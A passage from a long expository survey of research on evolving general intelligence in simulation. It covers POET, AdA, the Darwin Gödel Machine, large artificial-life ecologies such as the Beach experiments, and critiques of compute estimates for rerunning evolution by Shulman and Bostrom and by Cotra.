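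POET's success was still limited. Each of its walkers specialized in particular kinds of ground, and it can make only the kinds of course that its designers' way of describing courses allows. Once its walkers could handle all of those, it could not generate new kinds of challenge. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, describes the original as a foundation that still had trouble balancing creativity with optimization.

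### Many tasks for one agent

Opponents can also create new problems for one another. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had two teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. They used reinforcement learning instead of evolution, and rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. The teams went through six strategies:

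1. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away.
2. The hiders used boxes to build shelters.
3. The seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. The hiders moved the ramps out of the way and locked them in place.
5. The seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters.
6. The hiders locked the boxes before the seekers could use them.

Nobody rewarded the agents for using tools. Each strategy became useful because of what the other team had learned, as Nicholas Humphrey's account of primate intelligence would predict for rivals in a social group. Baker and colleagues also tested whether playing hide-and-seek helped the agents with other tasks, such as those that required memory or moving objects. It gave them a modest advantage on some and none on others. The arms race had produced impressive skills for hide-and-seek, but not a general ability to solve problems.

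DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to make the tasks more varied. In 2021 it introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space in which a program generated both the landscape and the game played in it. Two years later it trained an agent called AdA in a larger version, which Hughes and colleagues, some of whom worked on AdA, say had 25 billion possible task variants. The training program gave priority to tasks from which the agent could learn most. As training went on, AdA could do more and more tasks it had never practised, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries.

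AdA's weights stayed fixed during these tries, so it improved through its inner loop. It had learned how to explore a new situation and use what it found. This is closer to general intelligence than anything POET's walkers did, although all of AdA's tasks came from one kind of simulated world.

The variety of tasks probably explains more of this difference than the choice between evolution and reinforcement learning does. Each of POET's walkers trained mainly on one course, so it could succeed with a fixed way of moving. AdA rarely met the same task again, and a fixed response that worked in one task would fail in the next. But within a task, the rules stayed the same long enough for experience to be useful. David Stephens's theory predicts that animals should evolve learning under these conditions.

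This explanation has some direct support, because AdA's developers found that giving it more tasks helped it adapt to a wider range of new ones. Making the agent larger also helped, so variety was not the only factor. AdA and POET also differed in their networks, bodies and amount of computation. To separate these effects, someone would have to train the same network on the same tasks by evolution and by reinforcement learning, then vary the number of tasks for both.

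AdA slowed down too. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, and Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for roughly that long. They attribute the slowdown to both the limited range of tasks and the size of the network.

### Clune's programme

The computer scientist Jeff Clune, who had helped to create POET, proposed in *AI-GAs* (2019) that researchers automate the whole process of producing general AI. In what he calls the manual approach, people discover the necessary components one at a time and then work out how to combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would find the components and work out how to combine them by itself.

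Clune thinks such an algorithm has to search for the neural network's structure, search for the method by which the network learns, and generate suitable environments for it to learn in. He considers the third task the hardest and least studied, and describes POET as a first step towards it.

One of his arguments comes from the history of AI. Researchers first wrote image-recognition programs by hand, then designed some parts and let the computer learn the rest, and from about 2012 found that networks that learned everything from data worked better. He expects the design of learning systems to go the same way. His other argument is that evolution produced human minds from very simple beginnings, so we know this kind of approach can work.

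The second argument is weaker than Clune needs, because evolution had all of Earth's variety and an enormous amount of time. Clune acknowledges that nature used unfathomable amounts of computation, and that researchers would have to find a version that needs far less but keeps whatever made evolution succeed. The existence of such a version is an assumption. He thought his approach was somewhat more likely than the manual one to succeed first, but he was very uncertain.

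The most general AI systems of the following years were language models, which do not fit neatly into either approach. People designed them, but they learned most of their abilities from human writing. Clune himself argued in 2022 that AI would go further if it built on large collections of human data, and researchers in open-endedness began to use language models in their own programs.

### Language models as a source of variation

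Random changes usually break ordinary computer code, but a language model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that make sense, such as replacing a slow step with a faster one. It can also predict which results people would find interesting. Hughes and colleagues therefore expect language models to help with both variation and selection. They don't consider a language model open-ended by itself, because it is trained on a fixed set of data, and an observer who had learned all of that data would eventually find nothing new in the model's output.

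Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, evolves programs in this way. Language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system keeps good versions as starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve discovered a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The system requires an automatic test that can recognise a better answer, such as a count of multiplications, and no such test exists for general intelligence.

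The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune and colleagues described in the same month, applies the process to programs that write software. Each program is a language model plus code that gives it instructions and tools. The program changes this code, and the system tests the new version on a set of programming problems. Versions that score below the current best can stay in an archive and have descendants later, much as novelty search keeps unusual robots. The share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on one set and from about 14 to 31 per cent on another. The programs improved less without the archive, which supports the idea of keeping possible stepping stones even when they are not the best solutions so far.

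The language model inside the program never changed. Evolution found better ways to use the model's abilities, such as improved tools for editing files, but the ability to understand code was there from the start.

Other researchers have used language models to supply problems. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which the tasks change as the agents improve. Some adjust the difficulty of new tasks to how often the agent succeeds, and one, Socratic-SWE, makes new software-repair tasks from records of the agent's earlier work. These methods resemble POET's way of choosing courses, but with a much wider range of tasks. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, is an agent built on the language model Gemini that acts in video games and in worlds generated by another model. Gemini can also give SIMA 2 tasks and judge its attempts,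 so SIMA 2 can practise without a person doing either.

Zong and colleagues divide the field into three stages. At first the agents adapt to one another in a fixed environment, then the environment changes with them, and finally the system revises its own rules for making changes. Their formal definition of the last stage includes the result they hope for, that ability grows without limit. Some existing systems do revise some of their own rules, but this does not show that any of them will keep improving forever.

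They also use "evolution" broadly. Many of the systems they describe train one agent, or a few, by reinforcement learning, with no population in which some individuals leave more offspring than others. We may learn a lot from these systems about how to choose tasks, but little about natural selection.

The starting point matters even more for the question of whether evolution would produce general intelligence. A language model is trained on much of what people have written about mathematics, programming, goals and plans. When a system built on one solves a new kind of problem, the ability may come from the evolutionary process, from the text, or from both. In worlds populated by language models, such as TerraLingua (2026), the inhabitants can already talk and reason when the simulation starts, so it cannot show how those abilities would evolve in creatures that lacked them.

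An experiment can still compare two evolutionary methods that use the same language model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers did when they removed the archive. If one does better, the difference comes from the method. But both methods start with a model trained on human writing, which is the product of one successful run of evolution and thousands of years of culture. Such experiments therefore cannot show how often evolution would succeed if it began with nothing, or how much computation it would need. To find out, researchers have to start with untrained networks and keep human writing out of both the creatures and their world.

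## Large simulated ecologies without a set objective, 2019 to 2026

Some researchers start with untrained networks and no human writing. They have returned to the idea behind Tierra and PolyWorld, in which nobody sets a task and creatures only have to survive. They now run such worlds on graphics processors, which can update thousands of creatures at once, and hope that a large population will evolve behaviour that nobody thought to reward.

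### A reward for staying alive

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) models its world on online role-playing games with many players. Agents walk across a map of tiles, eat in forests, drink at the water's edge and fight. An emptied forest tile has only a 2.5 per cent chance of growing food again at each step, so the agents compete for food. Their only reward is one point for every step they stay alive.

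Neural MMO has no natural selection. The agents improve by reinforcement learning, and each new agent gets one of up to eight networks at random. A network whose agents die young therefore receives as many new agents as any other.

The researchers trained agents in worlds that held at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 of them, then put agents from different experiments into one world. Those from larger populations always lived longer. The larger populations also had more separate networks, one for every 16 agents, so this test cannot show whether having more agents or more networks helped. The researchers varied the two separately on a fixed map. The population explored more of the map when it had more agents, and the agents of each network kept to their own region when there were more networks. Competition can therefore push agents to specialise, because specialists avoid their rivals.

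Suarez and colleagues call competition a "curriculum magnifier" because it strengthens the lessons a world already contains. Adding more competitors to a world with little to learn doesn't give them more to learn. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a later contest on the Neural MMO platform, in which 16 teams with a total of 128 agents were ranked by score.

### Robots that could store knowledge

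In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) aimed directly at human intelligence. They could not simulate the physics of the whole Earth for billions of years, so they left out the evolution of bodies and perception and concentrated on culture that builds up over generations. They cite Michael Muthukrishna's model as a sign that such culture may not be hard to reproduce. That seems optimistic, because culture and brains drove each other's growth in his model only under a narrow range of conditions.

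JaxLife does have natural selection. An agent that has gathered enough energy can copy itself, with random changes to its network. The network's weights stay fixed during the agent's life, but the network has a memory. Agents can also send messages, make the ground more fertile and program robots. The robots use no energy and do not reproduce, and a program left in one could in principle serve later generations. The researchers wrote their own programs to show that robots could fertilise land, move agents and, in an unlimited world, perform any computation.

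The agents evolved much simpler behaviour. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents made diagonal stripes of fertile ground and travelled along them. The robots moved along the same stripes and helped produce food. Later the main stripe collapsed and energy use fell. The agents' actions became more sensitive to messages over time, except in a run with 256 agents, where sensitivity stayed near zero.

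Lu and colleagues describe this as rudimentary agriculture, tool use and communication, but the evidence for the last two is thin. An agent can react to a message that carries no useful information. One of the available programs makes a robot act out the nearest agent's message, so robots might follow agents around without any agent having learned to use them. Runs without robots or messages would help settle this, but the researchers leave those for later. They report no case of a generation improving on knowledge passed down from the one before.

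### Sixty thousand agents and a beach

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, made the agents simpler and the world much larger. Their maps were square grids, 64 to 1,024 cells on a side, and the largest held over 60,000 agents, each with its own network. The agents received no reward and did not learn during their lives. Networks changed only through small random errors when a parent copied its network to a child.

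An agent needs water, energy and biomass, the material from which the simulation builds bodies. To reproduce, it must collect enough spare biomass for its offspring. When it dies, its biomass stays in place, and new energy slowly grows on loose biomass. The total amount of biomass never changes, so where agents die affects where food grows.

The Beach world has sea on one side and dry land on the other, and a population there can die out by leaving too much biomass on land. Every agent can sense its own reserves and what is in its cell. In one run on a 256-cell map, agents with no other senses kept wandering ashore, failed to find their way back and died of thirst. Each death moved biomass from the sea to the land, until too little remained in the water to support the population. The last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

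Agents with a compass could escape this trap. In a similar run, around step 150,000, some began walking inland to eat and returning to drink. Within 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population lasted for the full two million steps. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and count it as present once loose biomass on land has fallen at least 10 per cent below its peak. The table gives the number of runs, out of four, in which agents mined or died out.

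| Cells per side | Agents at start | Mined, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mined, no compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that a large population can last without the skill. Three of the four populations without a compass on the largest map never mined, yet none had died out when the runs ended. Mining removed about 82 per cent of the biomass on land on the smallest map but 14 per cent on the largest, probably because an agent can carry only a limited amount of water and much of a large beach is out of reach.

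Bejjani and colleagues also tried four other landscapes on 512-cell maps. On an island, agents mined in all four runs with a compass and in three without one. On an isthmus, they mined in all four runs with a compass and in one without. Beside a channel, they mined in three runs with a compass and in none without, and around a lake they mined in two runs either way. Without a compass, every channel and lake population died out. The researchers suggest that the island and isthmus are easier because walking straight east or west always leads to water there.

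### Sight and attack

In a second set of experiments, every cell was sea and agents could kill. One group had a compass but could not see, while the other had a compass and could see the 7-by-7 square around each agent. The table shows averages over four runs.

| Cells per side | Population, with sight | Population, blind | Kills per attack, with sight | Kills per attack, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
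| 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Sighted agents moved less, ate more often and had larger populations than blind agents. They filled about 6 per cent of the cells on every map, while the blind agents' share fell from about 5 per cent on the smallest of these maps to 2 per cent on the largest. The blind agents tended to gather in the corners, and a larger map still has only four, so the advantage of sight probably grew partly because the blind agents' strategy works badly on large maps.

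Bejjani and colleagues suggest that sighted agents evolved specialised predation, since these agents attacked less often and usually killed when they did. The kill rates also need careful interpretation, because one attack hits every agent in a 3-by-3 square and can kill several when agents crowd together. Crowding may be why the blind agents on the smallest map killed more per attack than the sighted ones. When the researchers halved the strength of an attack, agents attacked less and the population grew, which is good evidence that selection had favoured attacking because it benefited the attacker.

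### Why larger worlds were more reliable

To measure the effect of map size more precisely, the researchers compared 192 Beach runs on 128-cell and 512-cell maps. At any given time, a population on the larger map was about 25 times less likely to die out and about six times more likely to begin mining. Larger maps can support more agents, so a bad mutation or an unlucky period is less likely to wipe out the population, and more births produce more mutations. A successful mutant also takes longer to spread across a large map, which gives other strategies, some of which may turn out to be better, more time to survive.

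Further tests support this explanation. Populations on a 256-cell map reached about the same size within 50,000 steps whether they began with 128 agents or 8,192. Adding resources let the map support more agents and made mining more common. On 256-cell maps, every population with the smallest network died out, as did half of those with the largest. On 512-cell maps, populations with either network size mined consistently. Mutation rates from about a fifth to two and a half times the usual value worked well, but much lower or higher rates led to extinction.

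Bejjani and colleagues also tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared 4 runs on maps 512 cells wide with 16 runs on maps 256 cells wide and 64 on maps 128 cells wide, so the total area was the same for each size. Agents with a compass mined in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, but unreliably in the smallest, where many populations died out. They conclude that larger worlds have different dynamics.

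That is right, but the difference may have a simple explanation. Suppose a 128-cell world has a 30 per cent chance of producing miners. A 512-cell world has the area of 16 such worlds, and the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7 per cent. Because the 16 patches are connected, miners from one can spread to the rest, including patches whose own inhabitants have died. A large world could therefore produce miners much more reliably without being any better at producing new kinds of behaviour.

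### What evolved

A fixed rule is enough to produce the agents' trips inland, which look purposeful because the agents travel far from water and come back before they die. The agents can sense how much water they carry and which way they face, so they can walk inland when they have plenty of water and towards the sea when they have little. Their networks have no memory, so they cannot remember where the sea is or why they set out. Such a rule would also explain why agents did best where one compass direction always leads to water.

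The agents' skill at mining is therefore narrow. If the biomass inland became poisonous, an agent that ate some and survived could not learn from the experience, because nothing in its network would change. The digger wasps that Gerard Baerends studied are far more capable in this respect, since each remembers overnight how much food each of her nests needs.

Agents that could see a 9-by-9 square did no better than those with the usual 7-by-7 view. The researchers think this is because an agent without memory can make little use of information about distant places. In Mugan and MacIver's simulations, by contrast, seeing further helped the prey because they could plan.

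### Do changing seasons make networks grow?

An agent without memory gains nothing from a world where learning is useful. Two experiments from the University of Cape Town gave agents the ability to learn and tested whether changing conditions favour larger networks, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts for brains. Both experiments chose parents by a score, so they had a set objective, but they test what an ecology without one might need.

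In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) evolved 150 networks at a time for 400 generations. The agents learned by reinforcement learning to eat food of some colours and avoid others, and the colours changed with the season. When larger networks used no extra energy, networks grew by similar amounts whether there was one season or four. When larger networks used more energy, agents with four seasons ended up with smaller networks than those with one or two, because they found less food and so had less energy for a network.

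This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the world required little flexibility. The edible colours differed between seasons, but a colour that was edible in one season was never poisonous in another. An agent could therefore succeed with a fixed list of up to eight colours, without noticing that the season had changed.

The second experiment, in 2026, was a better test. The colours were new in every trial, and in the unpredictable version they changed again with each season. Heesom-Green and colleagues evolved 150 networks for 1,100 generations, with 20 runs for each condition. As an agent foraged, its network changed according to the rewards it received. Energy use was again proportional to network size. Some populations had four seasons from the start, while others began with one and moved to four, either suddenly or in stages.

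When the changes were unpredictable, populations that had started in a stable world finished with larger networks and collected more food than those that had always had four seasons. When the changes were predictable, only the populations that were moved suddenly finished with larger networks, and they did not collect more food.

Networks hardly grew in the stable world, where the correlation between generation and network size was only 0.037. They shrank in changing worlds, so populations that started in a stable world had larger networks when change began. The experiment does not prove that the larger networks caused the better foraging, because these populations had also begun with an easier version of the task and might have evolved better ways of learning there. Researchers could separate the two explanations by limiting network size during the stable period and checking whether the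 advantage remains.

### What nobody has shown

No known published run, including those from 2026, has evolved untrained networks by survival alone into ones that can solve many kinds of problems. Most of the 2026 work is smaller than the Beach experiments. For example, *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) evolves at most 61 agents at a time, each with 300 weights. *Microcosmos* (Tensen, Regan and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator meant for much larger populations, in which flexible, threadlike creatures live in a realistic fluid. So far the creatures have evolved to swim and to find food by following a chemical.

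Other projects, such as *TerraLingua*, show more impressive behaviour but start from language models. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) retrained a model on its own programs that had freed storage space on a simulated computer network. After twelve rounds it freed about five times as much space, but its instructions included the goal of freeing space.

The best-supported explanation for the lack of general intelligence is that these worlds contain too few problems. In *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026) studied when agents would evolve to learn from one another's success. Each agent had a beacon that shone more brightly the more energy the agent had. In 20,000 runs, the agents had little use for the beacons, because they could do well by heading for the nearest item.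 When agents sensed only the items and themselves, about one in ten of the successful runs succeeded in the first generation, before any evolution. Agents did best with the fewest inputs, even when they could not tell food from poison as a result. Similarly, the smallest networks in the Beach experiments, with about 8,000 weights, were enough for mining on a large map.

The agents on the beach could not learn during their lives, which is enough to explain why they stayed narrow, but this does not explain the other failures. JaxLife's agents had memory, and PolyWorld's creatures and the foragers in Cape Town could learn, but none became general. Learning evolves only if its benefits justify the energy it uses. On the beach, the sea is always in the same direction, so selection would probably favour a fixed rule even if the agents had memory. If each newborn started on a coast that faced a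 different way, a compass would help only agents that could discover and remember where the water was.

Culture may be missing for a similar reason, because agents in a simple world know little worth passing on. JaxLife's robots gave agents a way to leave something useful behind, and agents in *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) could do so by releasing a chemical that outlasted them. In 20 runs of 50,000 generations, their behaviour was no more complex than in control runs where the chemical had no effect. However, one measure of complexity stayed at zero in both, so the agents may have been too simple for us to learn much from the test.

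The remaining explanation is scale. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) reports that the Beach researchers plan to scale up by spreading one world across many processors. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, hopes to see behaviour like that of an octopus or a bird, but says nobody knows whether this needs a huge world or a small, well-designed one. The results so far favour good design. The largest map had 256 times the area of the smallest, and its runs with sighted agents involved roughly 100 billion individual decisions, but the agents only evolved the same few skills more reliably. An even larger map would probably just produce more mining agents, unless it also gave them something new to learn.

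## The argument that computers could repeat evolution, 1976 to 2026

Some engineers and philosophers think the history of life shows that a simulation could evolve untrained networks into general problem solvers, though none has done so yet. They argue that because evolution produced human intelligence without a designer or a plan, people with fast computers should be able to produce something comparable.

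The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) made an early version of this argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He pointed out that vertebrates and molluscs evolved intelligence separately. One of his examples was a filmed octopus that inspected a lobster in a corked bowl, kept going back to its den, and finally pulled out the cork. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects all achieved before people did, and thought these examples should give engineers great confidence.

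Moravec thought engineers were held back by a lack of computing power. He estimated that human vision carries out 10,000 simple operations on a million-pixel image every second. A PDP-10, a common research computer of the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times slower. He thought electronics could close a gap of about this size within ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that existing ideas might not be enough even with a billion times the computing power. Running evolution on a computer is one possible answer, because evolution would find the ideas itself, but it would take far more computation than Moravec had in mind.

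Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long (by which he meant within centuries). He accepted that a critic could object that evolution needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck. He therefore suggested specifying in both premises that evolution worked mechanically and without miracles, which he took to rule out extraordinary luck. This makes the second premise easier to defend, but anyone who thinks we were extraordinarily lucky will now reject the first.

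### Two arguments in one

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, showed that the same facts about evolution can support two different arguments. Both begin with the claims that evolution produced human intelligence and that this was not hard for evolution to do, in the sense that most planets with life would also produce it. (Our own existence is poor evidence for the claim about other planets.)

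The *argument from problem difficulty* uses evolution to judge how hard it is to produce general intelligence. If a blind process could do it without great luck, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers, who can use any method they like, so they will probably do it before long.

The more specific *argument from evolutionary algorithms* holds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence. Running evolution on them should then give similar results.

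Almost everyone who accepts modern biology agrees that evolution produced human intelligence. But a simulation might have to reproduce human culture as well as the human brain.

The step from what evolution did to what engineers can do is much less certain. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it requires some optimism about engineers, which has to come from evidence outside the argument. Someone optimistic enough to expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution doesn't need the argument. Flight is a favourable comparison, but engineers still can't build a machine that grows from a seed and repairs itself, as a tree does. The best evidence about what AI engineers can do is now their own record, but their most general systems learned from human writing, which evolution did not have.

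The last premise, that engineers will solve any problem that isn't extremely difficult, is reasonable as long as they keep trying. Chalmers allows that war, lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop them.

### Counting the neurons

Whether computers will soon be able to repeat evolution depends partly on how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take. Shulman and Bostrom estimate this by multiplying the number of neurons alive at one time by the operations per second (FLOP/s) needed to simulate each neuron and by how long evolution took.

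Shulman and Bostrom leave out the time before nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago, and begin with insects. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and a honeybee just under a million, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, which is probably too generous, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵.

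A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, so simulating every neuron in real time would take 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Fitting a billion years into one year would take a billion times more, or 10³⁷ FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Using a simpler or more detailed neuron model would change this total enormously.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
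|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic neuron in many parts | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end matches the table, but their own inputs give a lower end of 10³⁴, a thousand times higher than the one they report. They may have counted the reduction from the abstract model twice.

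Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough depends on the correction. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of such growth would multiply the K computer's speed by 10¹⁵, to 10³¹ FLOP/s, which is the bottom of the printed range. With the bottom corrected to 10³⁴, even the least demanding model would take about 120 years.

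### Cotra's lower estimate

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP, which she called the *evolution anchor*. She assumed that the average animal in evolutionary history was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. At 10,000 FLOP/s each, they would together perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s. She multiplied this rate by the roughly 600 million years that nervous systems have existed, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds.

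Her total is about 3,000 times smaller than the 3 × 10⁴⁴ calculated using simple model neurons. We can see why by converting her number of worms into a number of neurons, given that the best-studied nematode has 302.

| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at one time | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ | 33 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1,000 | 33 | 30 |
| Seconds of evolution | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 3 |
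| Total FLOP | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁴¹ | about 3,000 |

Most of the difference between the two estimates comes, in nearly equal parts, from the number of neurons they count and the amount of computation they assign to each. Neither estimate is clearly better. Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s allows a little more than one operation per second for each of the worm's 7,500 or so connections, and a more realistic model of its nerve cells would need many more. She says she did not investigate these inputs very thoroughly.

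Cotra wanted to estimate how much computation it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train an AI system with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She was not proposing that anyone rerun evolution. The evolution anchor gave the highest of her six estimates, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, reports that she gave it a weight of 10 per cent. She also thought there was about a 10 per cent chance that even this estimate would be too low, and considered 25 per cent defensible.

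She thinks 10⁴¹ would probably be enough partly because of AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Training it took about 10²³ FLOP, which she estimates is less than all the world's animals performed in one second. If AI needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. AlphaStar is good evidence that engineers can produce a narrow skill with far less computation than evolution did. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because it can only play StarCraft II and began by learning from recorded human games.

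### Whose brains should count?

Nearly all the computation in both estimates takes place in animals that are not our ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at under ten million, with under 10¹¹ neurons each. The total is fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons, less than one ten-millionth of their figure for all animals. Early ancestors had much smaller brains but were probably more numerous. If the line that led to humans always had about 10¹⁸ living neurons, simulating that line alone would take about 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP.

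There are two reasons to include the other animals, though a programmer could probably leave out most of the worms. Some of the animals were the predators, prey and rivals that made intelligence useful. The rest belonged to lineages that might also have led to intelligence, and someone who starts a new simulation won't know in advance which lineage will succeed.

Both estimates may also leave out something important. Shulman and Bostrom mention an argument by Eric Baum that earlier evolution had organised the genome in a way that made later improvements easier to find. If so, a simulation would have to evolve a similar organisation, or its programmers would have to design one. Cotra adds that for animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

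### The world around the brains

An animal's neurons respond to what it senses, so a computer simulating them must also simulate the animal's surroundings. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) argued that Cotra's estimate leaves this out and could be too low by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Sempere gave a very wide range for the computing power a suitable world might need. The video game Minecraft runs on about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while a planned weather supercomputer would use 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to simulate the atmosphere alone.

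Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated that running one game of Minecraft for the whole of evolution would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible next to a total of 10⁴¹. But one game could not hold 10²¹ worms. Cotra allows 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm's brain, so if simulating each worm's surroundings took another 10,000 FLOP/s, the total would double. If every worm needed its own game, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

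Many animals can share one simulated world. If simulating the world took as much computation as simulating all the brains, each square metre of the Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, enough to run one copy of Minecraft for every 25 square metres. That might be enough for animals the size of a rat, but by Cotra's numbers the same 25 square metres would also contain 50 million worms. At the other extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules.

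Shulman and Bostrom had answered this kind of objection ten years before Sempere raised it. They thought the best environment for evolving intelligence probably wouldn't copy nature closely. A programmer could use abstract problems, such as proving theorems or playing simple games, and reward reasoning directly instead of fast reflexes or good eyesight. They also considered letting robots evolve in the real world, which would remove the need to simulate physics. But robots can't live faster than real time, so important steps might take millions of years.

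DeepMind's agent AdA gives this reply some support, because it learned to handle unfamiliar tasks in a world with simple physics. But simulated ecologies that need little computation have mostly rewarded a few narrow skills. A simple world may therefore reduce the computation needed for each run but make success much less likely.

Sempere's objection means that 10⁴¹ FLOP is not a safe upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence, but made little progress. They also noticed that anyone who designs a simpler world is guessing what would have been enough for evolution, rather than measuring what it used.

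### An estimate from sunlight

Ege Erdil instead estimated the total from the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun. He converted this energy to computation using the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows a computer to use to erase one bit, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

Living things come nowhere near this limit, so Ahuja and Schmidt used human efficiency instead. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the human brain's energy use and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the whole body's. They treat both as upper bounds because they assume the average living thing gets less computation from each joule than a human does.

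Sunlight and brain efficiency alone are not enough to derive these figures. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ joules of sunlight per second, or roughly 2 × 10³³ joules over Cotra's 10¹⁶ seconds. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. Multiplying the two gives about 10⁴⁷ FLOP, over a million times more than Ahuja and Schmidt's figure for the brain. Their bound would hold only if less than a millionth of the sunlight powered anything that counts as computation. That could be true, since most sunlight only warms the land and sea, but the estimate then depends mainly on this fraction.

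Their agreement with Cotra is therefore weak support for 10⁴¹, and they present their work as a draft that may contain errors. Even a correct bound of this kind would apply only to the computing that living things did. A computer might need far more to simulate them and their surroundings.

### What engineers could leave out

Natural selection was not trying to produce intelligence, so it spent most of its effort on other things. Shulman and Bostrom list several that an engineer could avoid:

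- Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell.
- Immune systems and parasites have competed throughout evolution with little benefit to intelligence.
- Nature keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal.
- Many animals die too young for learning to pay off, and a programmer can make the world less deadly.
- Evolution can get stuck on a design that works fairly well, while a programmer can provide a series of gradually harder tests.

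A test may also take much less time than an animal's whole life. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than necessary, and that reproduction is a poor measure of ability because it depends heavily on luck.

Simulating a smaller population might greatly reduce the computation needed, but the saving is difficult to estimate. Suppose a useful mutation occurs once in a billion births and gives its carriers a one per cent advantage. In a population of a billion, it will occur about once per generation. Most new mutations disappear by chance, but one should become established within about 50 generations and spread to half the population in about 2,100 more. In a single population of 10²¹, the mutation occurs immediately, but one copy's descendants would take about 4,900 generations to reach half. Even if many copies spread at once, the larger population would reach that point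 at most about 2,000 generations sooner, while each generation would need a trillion times as much computation.

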